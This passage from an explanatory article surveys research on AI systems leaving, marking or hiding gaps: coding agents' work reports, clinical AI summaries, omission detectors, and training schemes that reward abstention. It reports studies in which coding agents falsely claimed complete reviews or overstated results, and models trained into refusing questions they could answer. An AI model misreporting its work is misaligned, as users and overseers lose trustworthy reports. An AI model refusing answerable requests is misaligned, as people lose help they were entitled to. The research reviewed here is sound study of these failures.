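The agents left these gaps to save effort and marked only a fifth of them, although the prompts had asked them to describe what their review covered. Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had looked at every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77%, but their users knew to keep looking.

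Smyth and colleagues designed the jobs to be demanding and adjusted them until the behaviour appeared, so the rates don't apply to everyday work. Newer models have also replaced most of those in the table.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports by coding agents from real programming sessions against records of what the agents had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports (*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*). The sessions come from a collection called SWE-chat. Claude models wrote about 95% of the SWE-chat responses examined in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), so the result may not hold for other companies' agents.

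Yang and colleagues also sorted 339 claims that agents had retracted after users challenged them. In 69%, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. The largest group, 32% of the total, consisted of claims that something was complete when a part was missing. In one case, an agent tested a plugin with a mock client, which imitates the real program. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent reported that it should now start normally. When the user tried it with the real program, it froze, because the mock client didn't resemble the real program closely enough.

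In another case, the user wanted a dropdown menu for choosing domains. The agent changed one form, confirmed that the program still compiled, and reported that all changes were in place. But the page had separate controls for adding and editing entries, and those still used plain text boxes. A compiler could not have caught this, because the old text boxes were valid code. Marked holes would not have exposed the omission either, because an agent can't mark a requirement it has overlooked.

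Sorting out a disputed report took a median of three more messages from the user (average 4.3) and 5.6 minutes of the agent's time (average 12.7).

When agents do admit a gap, the admission seems reliable. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests coding agents on building or improving other agents, compared their final reports with the records. All nine reports that the records contradicted had claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure was contradicted. With only 21 such reports, the true error rate could still be as high as 13%, but the contrast makes sense because an agent has little reason to invent a failure.

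Companies now measure this themselves. Digital Applied (2026), summarising Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, gives a rate of 4.6% for dishonest summaries of code work, down from 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. But in Smyth and colleagues' test, Fable 5 claimed a complete review in 74% of its incomplete runs. The two tests measure different things, so a low rate on one kind of report doesn't guarantee honesty on another.

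Automatic checks can find many false reports. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra each report with the record of the work and asked it to find claims unfaithful to that record. With a one-line request, it found 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. With guidance based on the types of false claim Yang and colleagues had identified, it found 87%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The claims it missed could still mislead a user, but this check needs only records the agent has already produced.

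Holes make one part of the check much easier, because if an agent marks each one with the same unusual word, a plain text search can list them all for comparison with the report. A report of "all done" would then fail at once if the code still had three holes, without a second model having to judge it.

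## Summaries and records with gaps

A summary can read well with most of its source missing, because summaries are meant to leave things out, whereas a program with a missing line often fails to run. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to compare 2.9 million sentences from hospital notes with the summaries doctors had written of the same stays. The model judged that 64% of the sentences were unrelated to anything in the summary and that only 6% appeared there directly.

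When a summary leaves out a fact, the reader can't tell why. If a hospital summary doesn't mention allergies, the writer may have thought them unimportant, in which case the reader needs to do nothing. The notes may not cover allergies, in which case someone should ask the patient. Or the notes may conflict about penicillin, in which case someone should settle the matter before prescribing it. A mark such as "[allergies not recorded]" or "[notes conflict about penicillin allergy]" shows the reader which it is. Marking every omission would make the summary as long as the notes, so only the facts that matter to the reader need marks.

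### One dose in three versions

Suppose a model writes the discharge summary that a hospital sends to a patient's family doctor. The admission note lists bisoprolol, a heart drug, at 2.5 mg once a day. On the third day a doctor wrote "bisoprolol increased" without giving the new dose. The drug chart would show it, but the model hasn't received the chart.

| Version | What the model writes | What the family doctor may do |
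|---|---|---|
| Guessed | Discharged on bisoprolol 5 mg once daily. | Prescribe 5 mg, right or wrong |
| Silently dropped | Discharged on bisoprolol. | Renew the 2.5 mg already on file |
| Marked | Discharged on bisoprolol, increased from 2.5 mg once daily on day 3 [new dose not in the notes; see drug chart]. | Check the chart or ring the ward |

The guess is hard to catch because 5 mg is a plausible next step. The second version contains nothing false, and a careful doctor may notice the missing dose. But she could also assume nothing has changed and renew the old dose, which the hospital had decided was too low.

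The marked version keeps what the notes establish, that the dose went up, and points to the document with the answer. Because the pointer makes the gap quicker to fill, the model would need to be more confident to justify a guess under the earlier rule for abstaining. If the system can open the drug chart itself, it should do that first.

### How often clinical notes omit and invent

Reviewers of AI-written clinical notes usually find more omissions than inventions. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, collected comments from ten doctors on 147 summaries of patients' records. The doctors made 46 comments about missing information and 5 about invented or wrong information. However, the tool used the original GPT-4 from March 2023 and could handle only 8,192 tokens at a time, so some notes never reached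 the model.

Three other evaluations also graded how serious the errors were. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (Draper, Cox and colleagues, 2025) tested seven commercial AI scribes, which turn recorded consultations into notes, on eight acted consultations. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), doctors checked 450 notes that a model wrote under 18 set-ups. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) examined GPT-4's summaries of 100 real emergency visits.

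| Study | Omissions | Inventions | Severity of omissions | Severity of inventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draper and colleagues | 83.8% of errors | 7.8% of errors | 5.3% serious | 18.8% serious |
| Asgari and colleagues | 3.45% of transcript sentences | 1.47% of note sentences | 16.7% major | 44% major |
| Williams and colleagues | In 47% of summaries | In 42% of summaries | Average harm 0.67 out of 7 | Average harm 0.42 out of 7 |

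In the first two studies, a typical invention was more serious than a typical omission, but omissions were so much more common that they made up most of the serious errors. Omissions accounted for 60% of the serious errors in Draper and colleagues' study. Asgari and colleagues counted 286 major omissions and 84 major inventions, where "major" meant that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. In Williams and colleagues' study, the doctor gave omissions a higher average harm score than inventions, though both averages were low.

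These counts depend heavily on what the reviewer thinks a note should contain. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and had AI models review the 565 notes. Omissions were only 23.1% of the errors they confirmed, compared with 54% to 86% in earlier audits. They then re-reviewed a fifth of the notes with the same model but different instructions. The model confirmed 9.3% of the suspected errors when told to reject any that could reasonably be defended, and 79.0% under a lenient instruction. A doctor judged nine errors that the strict review had rejected and thought all nine were genuine. The evidence that notes omit important facts is therefore strong, but no single percentage describes how often they do.

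Doctors' notes aren't complete either. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports that all 98 clinician-written notes in two public collections differed from their transcripts in at least one material way. In the larger collection, 56% of all discrepancies, including minor ones, were missing facts. An AI summary that omits something may be no worse than the doctor's note it replaces, though a doctor who saw the patient can remember what she left out.

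### Inventions that fill a blank

Models sometimes invent details where the source has a gap. The emergency notes in Williams and colleagues' study had words missing because the hospital had removed details that might identify patients. GPT-4 filled in such blanks 15 times, nearly a third of all the details it invented, although its instructions were to add nothing. In one summary it wrote that the patient had vertigo, "likely due to a stroke", when the diagnosis was a migraine. That error scored 6 out of 7 for potential harm, the highest score in the study.

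Ordinary hospital records don't have words removed for privacy, and GPT-4 is now an old model. But the result shows that if another model later summarises a text with gaps, it may fill them in, so "[new dose not in the notes]" could become "5 mg".

Templates create similar blanks. Fox and colleagues gave the scribes no patient records, and some notes contained invented names, other identity details or dates. At least one confirmed failure appeared in 31.3% of notes, or 24.8% if those errors are excluded. Two of the three products also wrote physical examinations into notes of telephone consultations. During one call, the doctor said she would normally examine the patient at that point but couldn't, and the note still described the rash under "physical examination", where the correct entry was "[not examined: telephone consultation]".

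Asgari and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling the model to write "[NOT MENTIONED]" when the consultation didn't cover something. In a later prompt, they also told it to record a medical problem's status as "unknown" if nobody had stated it. Major inventions fell from 4 with the first prompt to 1 with the second, and major omissions fell from 24 to 10, in 25 notes per prompt. They attribute part of the improvement to the "unknown" instruction, but the second prompt also had a new template and more detailed rules about medicines, allergies and symptoms, any of which could have helped. It also included conflicting instructions to write "[NOT MENTIONED]" and to leave out any section with no information. Leaving out the section means the gap isn't marked.

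### Finding what a summary left out

Checking a summary for inventions means comparing each of its claims with the source. Checking for omissions means deciding which of the hundreds of sentences in the source belonged in the summary, and models that simply judge whether a note is complete do this badly. Lin and colleagues' detector, OmitEHR, learns what belongs from past practice, in three steps:

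1. A model trains on 3,500 hospital stays to predict which sentences in the notes a doctor's summary would reflect.
2. For a new patient, it ranks every sentence in the notes and keeps the top 100.
3. A language model checks whether the AI-written summary covers each of the 100, and OmitEHR lists those it doesn't.

Lin and colleagues compared this with a system that asks a language model to rate the importance of every sentence. Two doctors reviewed each system's top ten suggestions for 25 AI-written summaries, without knowing which system had produced which suggestion.

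| | OmitEHR | Language model rates importance |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions reviewed | 250 | 250 |
| Confirmed by at least one doctor | 141 (56%) | 83 (33%) |
| Confirmed by both doctors | 71 (28%) | 17 (7%) |
| Confirmed by at least one, per summary | 5.64 | 3.32 |

OmitEHR also cost 3 to 13 cents per summary, about a sixth as much as the alternative. But the two doctors agreed on only half of the omissions that either confirmed, which suggests that importance is partly a matter of opinion. The review included no decoys, such as facts the summary did cover, so it can't show how readily the doctors accepted a bad suggestion.

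The test measured how many of OmitEHR's suggestions were right, not how many omissions it missed. OmitEHR probably misses many, because on average its top 100 sentences contained only 52% of those that the doctor's summary reflected, although some of the other 48% may have repeated the same facts. Because it learns from doctors' summaries, it may also learn to overlook whatever doctors habitually leave out.

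The suggestions are useful only if someone acts on them. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar system that puts blue flags on source sentences the summary probably should have included and red flags on summary sentences the source may not support. Three doctors completed 75 reviews, about half of them with the flags. The share of omissions that either the doctor or a flag pointed out rose from 50.4% to 79.0%, and a review still took about 11 minutes. But that share counts every correct flag as a success, whatever the doctor did with it. The share that doctors highlighted themselves rose only from 50.4% to 60.3%, which could be chance, and an automatic check found that the edited summaries improved about as much without flags as with them.

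The flags also stop being selective on long records. To keep the average share of missed omissions below 15%, CARE had to flag 62% to 72% of source sentences in three of its five collections, so a doctor would have to reread most of the record.

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, use a different approach that doesn't search the summary for the missing fact. They change the fact in the source and measure whether the same summary becomes less likely. For example, they change "Nearly three quarters of primary schools performed well" to "Nearly two thirds". A language model then calculates the average log-probability of the summary's tokens with each version of the source in front of it:

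drop = average with the original source − average with the changed source

If the summary mentions three quarters, it should fit the changed source much less well. If it leaves the figure out, the fit should drop only a little, so a small drop is a sign of an omission.

The test used 80 pairs of meeting summaries, identical except that one omitted a chosen fact. With one change per fact, the AUC was 0.71 to 0.78 across four open models. Averaging over up to three changes raised it to 0.76 to 0.83, compared with 0.64 for the best method that only compared texts. When the researchers mismatched the changes and the facts, the AUC fell to about 0.54, so the method responds to the particular fact.

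But it also responds to wording. Rewriting "nearly three quarters" as "almost 75%" changes no facts, but it can lower the likelihood of a summary that copied the original phrase. Karkehabadi and colleagues therefore subtracted the average drop caused by such paraphrases from the drop caused by a single factual change. If a factual change lowered the average by 0.30 and a paraphrase lowered it by 0.20, only 0.10 would count. With this correction, the AUC fell from 0.71–0.78 to 0.59–0.62. Much of the original score apparently came from shared phrasing, which is a serious weakness because good summaries often reword their sources. The method also doesn't identify which facts matter, so someone has to choose the one to test.

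None of these detectors could supply the missing bisoprolol dose, because they look for facts that are in the source but not in the summary, and the new dose is in neither. OmitEHR might list the sentence "bisoprolol increased", but only the summary's writer, or someone checking the notes for gaps, can report that the notes don't include the new dose.

### Cutting doubtful text from a finished summary

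Deleting unsupported details makes a summary more accurate, but it can damage the surrounding sentences. *Improving Factual Consistency in Summarization with Compression-Based Post-Editing* (Fabbri, Choubey and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways of removing names, dates and numbers that don't appear in the original news article. One deletes the detail and some surrounding words by fixed rules. The other, which the researchers developed, uses a model trained to shorten the sentence so that it still reads well without the detail.

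One summary included the claim that oil prices "languished at $28 a barrel for much of the year", a price that wasn't in the article. Deletion left "languished at a for much of the year", while shortening gave "languished for much of the year". The table shows results for summaries by BART, a small model from before ChatGPT.

| | Details found in the article | Grammar score | Details from the reference summary included |
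|---|---|---|---|
| Original summary | 62% | 98.8 | 55% |
| Deletion | 99% | 93.3 | 36% |
| Shortening | 80% | 98.6 | 44% |

The last column overstates the loss of content, because many of the human-written reference summaries also contained details that weren't in the article. When the researchers removed those details from the references, the edited summaries matched the references slightly better than the unedited summaries did.

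The broken sentence at least shows that something is missing, while the shortened one hides the gap completely. A bracket, as in "languished at [price not in the article] for much of the year", would have kept the grammar and shown the gap, but neither method used one.

Deletion does more harm when the system can't tell good sentences from bad ones. In *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write chest X-ray reports with a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence. They removed sentences that scored below various thresholds and checked the rest against existing reports on the same X-rays.

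| Confidence required | Sentences kept | Share supported |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,317 | 42% |
| 6 or more | 4,634 | 47% |
| 8 or more | 2,106 | 56% |
| 10 | 53 | 64% |

On these figures, requiring 8 or more removes about three-quarters of the unsupported sentences but also more than half of the supported ones. At the strictest threshold, hardly any text is left, and a score that also penalises missing findings falls from 0.262 to 0.097. Bani-Harouni and colleagues conclude that doubtful sentences should go to a person for review instead of being deleted.

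Silently deleting doubtful text is especially risky in an X-ray report, because a doctor may take the absence of a finding to mean that the radiologist looked and found nothing. If the model removes a doubtful sentence about a shadow on the lung, the doctor may think the lung is clear. If the model instead writes "[possible finding in right lung, not confirmed]", someone would know to check the image again.

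### Blanks in transcripts

The Association for Healthcare Documentation Integrity (AHDI) tells medical transcriptionists to leave a blank and flag it when they can't make out something important in a doctor's dictation. They should never "close up" the space, because the transcript would then look complete. AHDI also advises against filling the gap with a questionable phrase marked "[sic]". McGraw Hill's *Transcription Guidelines* similarly tell medical assistants to add nothing, flag whatever is unclear and ask the doctor at a convenient time.

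That last step makes a medical blank temporary, because the doctor who dictated the note can usually say what she meant. In a court transcript, "[inaudible]" may have to stay, because the transcript records what people said, and a word someone supplies later from memory may not be the one the witness used. An AI summary can have either kind of gap. The hospital can look up the bisoprolol dose, but it may be impossible to recover a symptom that the patient mumbled during a recorded consultation.

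Employers sometimes discourage transcriptionists from leaving blanks. Brenda Hurley, a former president of AHDI, told Radiology Today that they were "limited to the number of blanks we are allowed to leave". Such a limit can reduce careless blanks, but it also rewards guessing, as ordinary exam marking does. A company that judged an AI scribe by how few gaps it left would create the same incentive to guess.

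Someone also needs to resolve the blanks. AHDI's *Healthcare Documentation Quality Assessment and Management Best Practices* (2025) includes a checklist item for this. It lists causes of blanks including poor dictation, conflicting details, unknown people or places, and text copied from an earlier document that already had a blank. If nobody fills a blank, copying can spread it through a patient's records.

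Some hospitals use software to enforce the follow-up. According to Houston Methodist's *Full Dictation Transcription Changes*, its system puts three asterisks wherever the dictation was inaudible, and the doctor can't sign the document until she has dealt with each one. The same requirement would work for gaps in an AI-written discharge summary, but a hurried doctor could replace the asterisks with a guess. She should therefore also be able to leave a gap and sign by confirming that the information isn't available. The summary should then name someone the next reader can ask.

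## Training a model to leave gaps

Transcriptionists are taught to leave blanks, but language models mostly learn not to. After pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, developers usually train it in two more stages, both of which discourage gaps. They first fine-tune it on questions with reference answers, then use reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

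Reference answers are complete. If every reference biography gives a year of birth, training teaches the model to write one even when it hasn't learned the correct year. *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025) cites earlier findings that fine-tuning a model on facts it hasn't already learned makes it invent more facts.

In reinforcement learning, a right answer typically earns 1 point and any other response earns 0, so a model can gain points by guessing but never by saying "I don't know". In the *TruthRL* (2025) experiments, this scoring quickly reduced abstention to almost nothing. Kirichenko and colleagues measured the effect of each training stage and found that reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks made a model worse at abstaining when it should.

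### HALT: editing the reference answers

HALT replaces the reference answers with ones that contain only what the model can already get right. It has six steps:

1. The pretrained model sees four sample questions with answers, then answers a new question five times.
2. A program or another model splits each answer into fragments: single facts in a biography, steps in a maths solution, sentences in a medical answer, or lines of code.
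3. A larger model, Llama3-405B, checks the fragments against a Wikipedia article or a reference solution. It judges biographical facts one by one. In the other answers it looks for the first error and counts everything after it as wrong.
4. HALT picks one of the five answers.
5. In a biography, it deletes the wrong facts. In the other answers, it replaces the first wrong fragment and everything after it with "Unsure from here".
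6. The model trains on the edited answers.

HALT would delete the year from the Curie sentence and leave "who won the Nobel Prize". It therefore trains a model to omit facts from biographies without marking the gap, but to mark gaps everywhere else. The exception is a biography with no correct facts, which becomes "Unsure from here".

The choice in step 4 sets the trade-off between correctness and completeness. One question in the paper is what fraction of a rectangle a triangle covers if both have a base of 8 and a height of 5. At the most cautious setting, the training answer gives only the triangle's area, 20. The middle setting adds the rectangle's area, 40, and the least cautious adds the final answer, one half. A worse sample shows where the model sometimes goes wrong, so training on it teaches the model to stop sooner. The researchers used only the three most accurate of the five samples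 because training on the worst two could lead to a model that produced almost nothing correct.

They then trained one Llama3-70B model on all four kinds of question at the cautious setting. It got 87% of its fragments right, compared with 51% after ordinary fine-tuning. The paper reports that this model kept 53% of the completeness of ordinary fine-tuning, and elsewhere that its completeness was 25% on average, which is an absolute figure. Together these imply that the ordinary model supplied about 47% of the fragments a full answer needs (0.25/0.53), which is plausible for a model that is right about half the time. The "51% completeness" in the introduction makes sense only as another relative figure.

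Treating these averages as totals gives a rough idea of the trade-off. For every 100 fragments that full answers needed, ordinary fine-tuning gave about 47 right ones and 45 wrong ones, while HALT gave 25 right and 4 wrong. If a right fragment earns 1 point, HALT scores higher when a wrong one loses more than about half a point.

The table shows F1 scores for Llama3-70B models, each trained on one kind of question. F1 here gives correctness and completeness equal weight. "Trimmed" answers lose fragments from the end, correct or not, until they are on average as short as HALT's.

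| | Ordinary fine-tuning | Trained to answer fully or abstain | Trimmed | HALT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| Mathematics | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Medicine | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Code | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.41 |

HALT beat all-or-nothing training on every kind of question, with the largest margin on code, where many programs start well and then go wrong. It clearly improved on ordinary fine-tuning only for biographies. In medicine, where the pretrained model already got 84% of its fragments right, trimming did just as well.

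An AI judge also compared HALT's answers with those of the base model. Excluding ties, it preferred HALT's biographies 66% of the time but its other answers only 42% to 45%, presumably because a solution that stops early has no final answer. HALT also withholds all code after an error, including lines that don't depend on it, when leaving out only the faulty part might have been enough.

A variant called Add-On HALT keeps the doubtful fragments and labels them "Uncertain". A reader who ignores the labeled fragments gets about the same improvement in correctness as with ordinary HALT, and one who reads everything gets answers about as complete as after ordinary fine-tuning. This suits a programmer who would rather fix a doubtful line than write it herself. The researchers didn't try it on biographies, because a model could add any number of "uncertain" facts about a person.

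### Giving "I don't know" a score

Reinforcement learning can also encourage gaps if the scoring changes. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) introduced Reinforced Hesitation, in which a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer incurs a fixed penalty. This is the confidence-target rule described earlier, used for training instead of testing.

Suppose a model answers "When did Marie Curie win the physics prize?" four times. It writes 1903 once, 1901 twice and "I don't know" once. Training scores each answer and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

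| Answer | Usual score | Difference from average | Score with a penalty of 3 | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1903 | 1 | +0.75 | 1 | +2.25 |
| 1901 (twice) | 0 | −0.25 | −3 | −1.75 |
| I don't know | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | +1.25 |

The usual scoring discourages "I don't know" exactly as much as the wrong answer, 1901. With the penalty for wrong answers, training encourages "I don't know", though less than it encourages the right answer.

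Mohamadi and colleagues first trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, on puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. Without a penalty, it answered everything and got about 15% wrong. With a penalty of 1, it got less than 2% wrong and abstained on about 10% of the easy puzzles and 60% of the hard ones.

They then trained a somewhat larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on competition maths problems. Without a penalty, it got 88.6% right and 11.4% wrong. A penalty of 1 reduced right answers by one percentage point and wrong answers by five. A penalty of 10 reduced right answers by about 26 points and wrong answers by only nine. The smaller penalty therefore achieved most of the reduction in errors while losing far fewer right answers.

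Ideally, a user could tell one model how cautious to be. When Mohamadi and colleagues put the penalty in the prompt during training, the model's abstention rate changed by only 8 points across the range of penalties, compared with 34 points for models trained separately. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) similarly found that their model hardly responded to a stated confidence threshold and abstained too often even when the threshold was zero.

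Asking again can fill some of the gaps. Mohamadi and colleagues gave the model trained with a penalty of 1 up to 64 tries at each puzzle, stopping when it gave an answer. Abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, and wrong ones rose from about 3% to 7%. About a fifth of the added answers were wrong, a far higher share than among the puzzles the model answered on the first try.

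### Scoring each claim

If a grader gives the Curie sentence a single score of −3 because the year is wrong, training makes "Polish" and "physicist" less likely along with "1901". Scoring each claim separately gives the sentence a total of 3 − 3 = 0 and the version with a gap a total of 3. But if training applies this total to the whole text, the model still gets no signal about which words to change.

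In *BALTO*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) therefore assign each score to the words responsible for it. They found that on average only 2.8% of the tokens in Qwen3-8B's answers to financial questions were unsupported. Yet when the model answered each question eight times, 95% of the sets contained at least one answer with an error. A pass-or-fail grade for a whole answer would penalize a lot of supported text.

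In BALTO, a language model extracts the claims from an answer, checks them against the supplied documents and finds the smallest wrong part of each false claim. Each wrong token scores −1. The tokens in supported claims split a positive total equal in size to the total penalty, and all other tokens score 0. With 2 wrong tokens and 8 supported ones, each supported token gets +0.25. An answer without errors gets no score, so the model being trained can't gain by padding it with safe facts.

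The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B on the financial questions. The last column is a score for how well the answers preserve the information in the untrained model's answers.

| What training rewards or penalises | Answers with no unsupported claim | Information preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained model) | 34.6% | – |
| Whole answer, pass or fail | 90.2% | 39.1% |
| Whole answer, share of claims supported | 91.7% | 51.1% |
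| Wrong tokens only | 78.2% | 36.1% |
| Wrong tokens, with a fixed +1 for supported ones | 49.6% | 77.4% |
| BALTO, penalising the whole false claim | 82.4% | 46.8% |
| BALTO | 92.5% | 57.9% |

Penalties alone made the answers less informative, while a fixed reward for every supported token produced informative answers with many errors. Balancing penalties and rewards worked best but still lost a lot of information. Li and colleagues multiply the two percentages to get an overall score, counting the untrained model's information as 100%. On the financial questions, BALTO raised the larger model's score from 34.6 to 53.6 but lowered the smaller Qwen3-4B's from 57.1 to 37.3.

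The grader's mistakes also matter, especially when it marks supported text as wrong. When Li and colleagues labelled a random 20% of the supported tokens as wrong, the overall score fell from 53.6 to 33.2. Missing 20% of the wrong tokens lowered it only to 48.7. In a human check of 90 examples, about a fifth of the claims the grader had marked as unsupported were supported.

BALTO doesn't teach a model to mark its gaps. "[year not known]" isn't a factual claim about Curie, so it would score 0, the same as leaving the year out silently. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) comes closer by rewarding a special marker that the model writes when it becomes unsure during its reasoning. The scores, from best to worst, are 5, 3.5, 0 and −2, with the lowest for a wrong answer without a marker. If a right answer earns 5 without the marker and 3.5 with it, and a marked wrong answer gets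 0, the marker pays off when

3.5p > 5p − 2(1 − p)

which means when the chance of being right, p, is below about 57%. A model that uses the marker more than twice loses points, so it can't protect itself by marking everything. It must still give a final answer, however, so it learns to flag doubt and not to leave a gap.

Checking every claim takes a lot of work, so Wu and colleagues check only the final answer to a maths problem. Their model writes its solution in steps and gives a confidence for each. The system highlights the doubtful steps instead of replacing them with "I don't know", which would often make the solution incoherent. During training, the system combines the step confidences into one number and scores that number against whether the final answer was right.

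How the system combines the confidences for each step affects how well the model learns to find wrong steps. If the system multiplies them, ten steps at 80% give an overall confidence of 11%, which may be about right for a bad solution even though 80% is too high for its worst step. If it takes the lowest number, the model can reach 11% only by giving some step 11%. On 100 very hard problems, the AUC for finding wrong steps was 0.62 before training, 0.74 after training with multiplication and 0.79 after training with the lowest number.

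*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) applies the idea to factual text. The model learns to write separate claims with a confidence for each, and only those that meet a threshold reach the reader.

### Withholding to avoid risk

A model that is penalized for errors but not for abstaining may learn to abstain. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested two small models, Trust-Align 3B and 7B, which other researchers had fine-tuned to abstain when they lacked support for an answer. The 7B model correctly abstained on 90% of unanswerable questions, up from 57% before fine-tuning, but attempted only 43% of the answerable ones. Its accuracy fell from 58% to 25%. The paper concludes that this training moves a model along the trade-off between answering and abstaining but does not improve the trade-off itself.

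The extreme case is a model that never answers, which is what Mohamadi and colleagues got on the puzzles with a penalty of 20. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how this can happen even if the model knows many of the answers. Training learns from what a model tries. As it abstains more, it tries fewer answers, and the signal that could reward the right ones fades. Developers usually add a second force that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, but it fades at the same rate. If P is the probability of answering, the factor

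P × (1 − P)

scales both forces. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand. The collapse can start if answering every training question would lose points on average and the model's decisions on easy and hard questions are linked.

To test this, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard questions that met those conditions. On 500 easy questions kept out of training, the model's median probability of answering fell from 100% to under 1% within ten training steps. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. Removing the reward signal from the hard questions prevented this collapse. A larger model also collapsed, but recovered after more than 6,000 steps. The average training score rises towards zero during such a collapse, so a developer watching only that number would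 think the model was improving.

The theory roughly fits the puzzle results as well. The model trained without a penalty got about 84% right and 16% wrong, so answering everything would break even at a penalty of about 5. At a penalty of 10, abstention on easy puzzles rose to 97% before falling to 10%, and at 20 it never came back down.

Che and colleagues propose training the model to answer every question and report its confidence, then applying a confidence threshold only when people use it. This raised the share of questions the small model answered from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose too. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) likewise recommends ordinary training with a separate confidence estimator, because models trained to abstain tend to reach similar answer rates whatever the incentive. But Mohamadi and colleagues found that Reinforced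 Hesitation scored better than a confidence-trained model on the maths problems whenever errors carried a penalty. Che and colleagues designed their training mixture to cause the collapse, so ordinary mixtures may be safer.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) keeps abstention in training but changes its reward. Before training, the researchers measure how often the model answers each question correctly. If it succeeds 80% of the time, the reward for abstaining is 0.2, so it should answer. If it succeeds 10% of the time, the reward for abstaining is 0.9. The training also penalizes the model for abstaining more often across a batch of questions than these success rates justify.

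### Short answers, padding and unseen omissions

A biography with one fact and a biography with 50 both have perfect precision if every fact is correct, but the short one is much easier to write. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that rewarding precision alone could lead to shorter, less detailed answers, and that rewarding detail as well led to padding. When they asked an early version of their model who Leon Wildes was, it said he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work weren't readily available. Admitting the gap was fine, but the model then filled the space with many correct facts about immigration law, because training had rewarded such padding.

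The solution also checks whether another model prefers this answer to the original model's. The table shows averages over six sets of questions for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Reward | Precision | Correct claims | Wrong claims | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
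| Precision and preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |

Rewarding both precision and detail gave the highest precision and the most correct claims, but the least useful answers. Adding the comparison lowered precision only a little and made the answers slightly better than the originals.

None of these scores shows whether the model has dropped the one fact the user wanted. A grader that checks only the claims in an answer can't detect a missing one, so a model can leave facts out without losing points. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) partly fixes this with a checklist of facts that the original model stated and the researchers verified. The grader marks each fact as present, contradicted or missing, and the model loses points for leaving out one it knew. The grader would still miss the omission of a fact that isn't on the list. Grammformer's reward solves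 the same problem for code by giving holes no credit for length.

A grader may also accept any "I don't know" without checking what follows. *Abstain-R1* (2026) therefore also rewards the explanation after a refusal, for example when it names a condition the question left out. In *DeclineCraft*'s tests, the resulting 3B model was 45% accurate, compared with 49% for the model it was trained from. This drop was far smaller than Trust-Align's, but the Abstain-R1 model was run with its own prompt, so the comparison isn't exact.

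Summaries can become overly cautious in a similar way. In *Towards Agents That Know When They Don't Know* (2025), a model that summarised medical data got only 27% of its claims right when trained without a reward for low uncertainty. Introducing the reward late in training raised this to 67%, but left the summaries cautious and shallow. With the best schedule, at least 90% of claims were correct on both datasets, but only 43% were useful on one of them.

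### Keeping confidence tied to ability

Training confidence on its own creates a perverse incentive. A common score for it is

1 − (result − confidence)²

where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that always answers wrongly and reports 0% confidence gets a perfect score. This can really happen: in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), training on this score alone took accuracy from 9% to zero. Adding a reward for right answers raised it to 21%. Che and colleagues show that the reward for being right must carry more weight than the confidence score to remove the incentive completely.

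A model's skill at judging its own answers can also fail to carry over fully to a new subject. Wu and colleagues trained their model only on maths and then tested it on SimpleQA's factual questions. The AUC rose from 0.56 to 0.70, so some of the skill transferred, but the model's stated confidence was still far from its accuracy, which was just 6%.

A model's ability can also change after developers decide where its gaps belong. HALT's edited answers reflect what the pretrained model got right, and the refusal scores in *To Answer or to Abstain* come from an earlier version of the model. If further training teaches the model Curie's dates, the old examples will still train it to leave them out. Developers can fix this by collecting fresh answers from the current model and rebuilding the examples, but they then have to check the answers again.

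### What developers' written rules ask for

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents describing how their models should behave, which can guide graders and shape users' expectations. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, ranks giving no answer above giving a wrong one and below giving a right one, whether or not the answer is hedged. It also tells the model to express uncertainty when doing so should affect what the user does. Both rules support leaving a gap when a guess is likely to be wrong.

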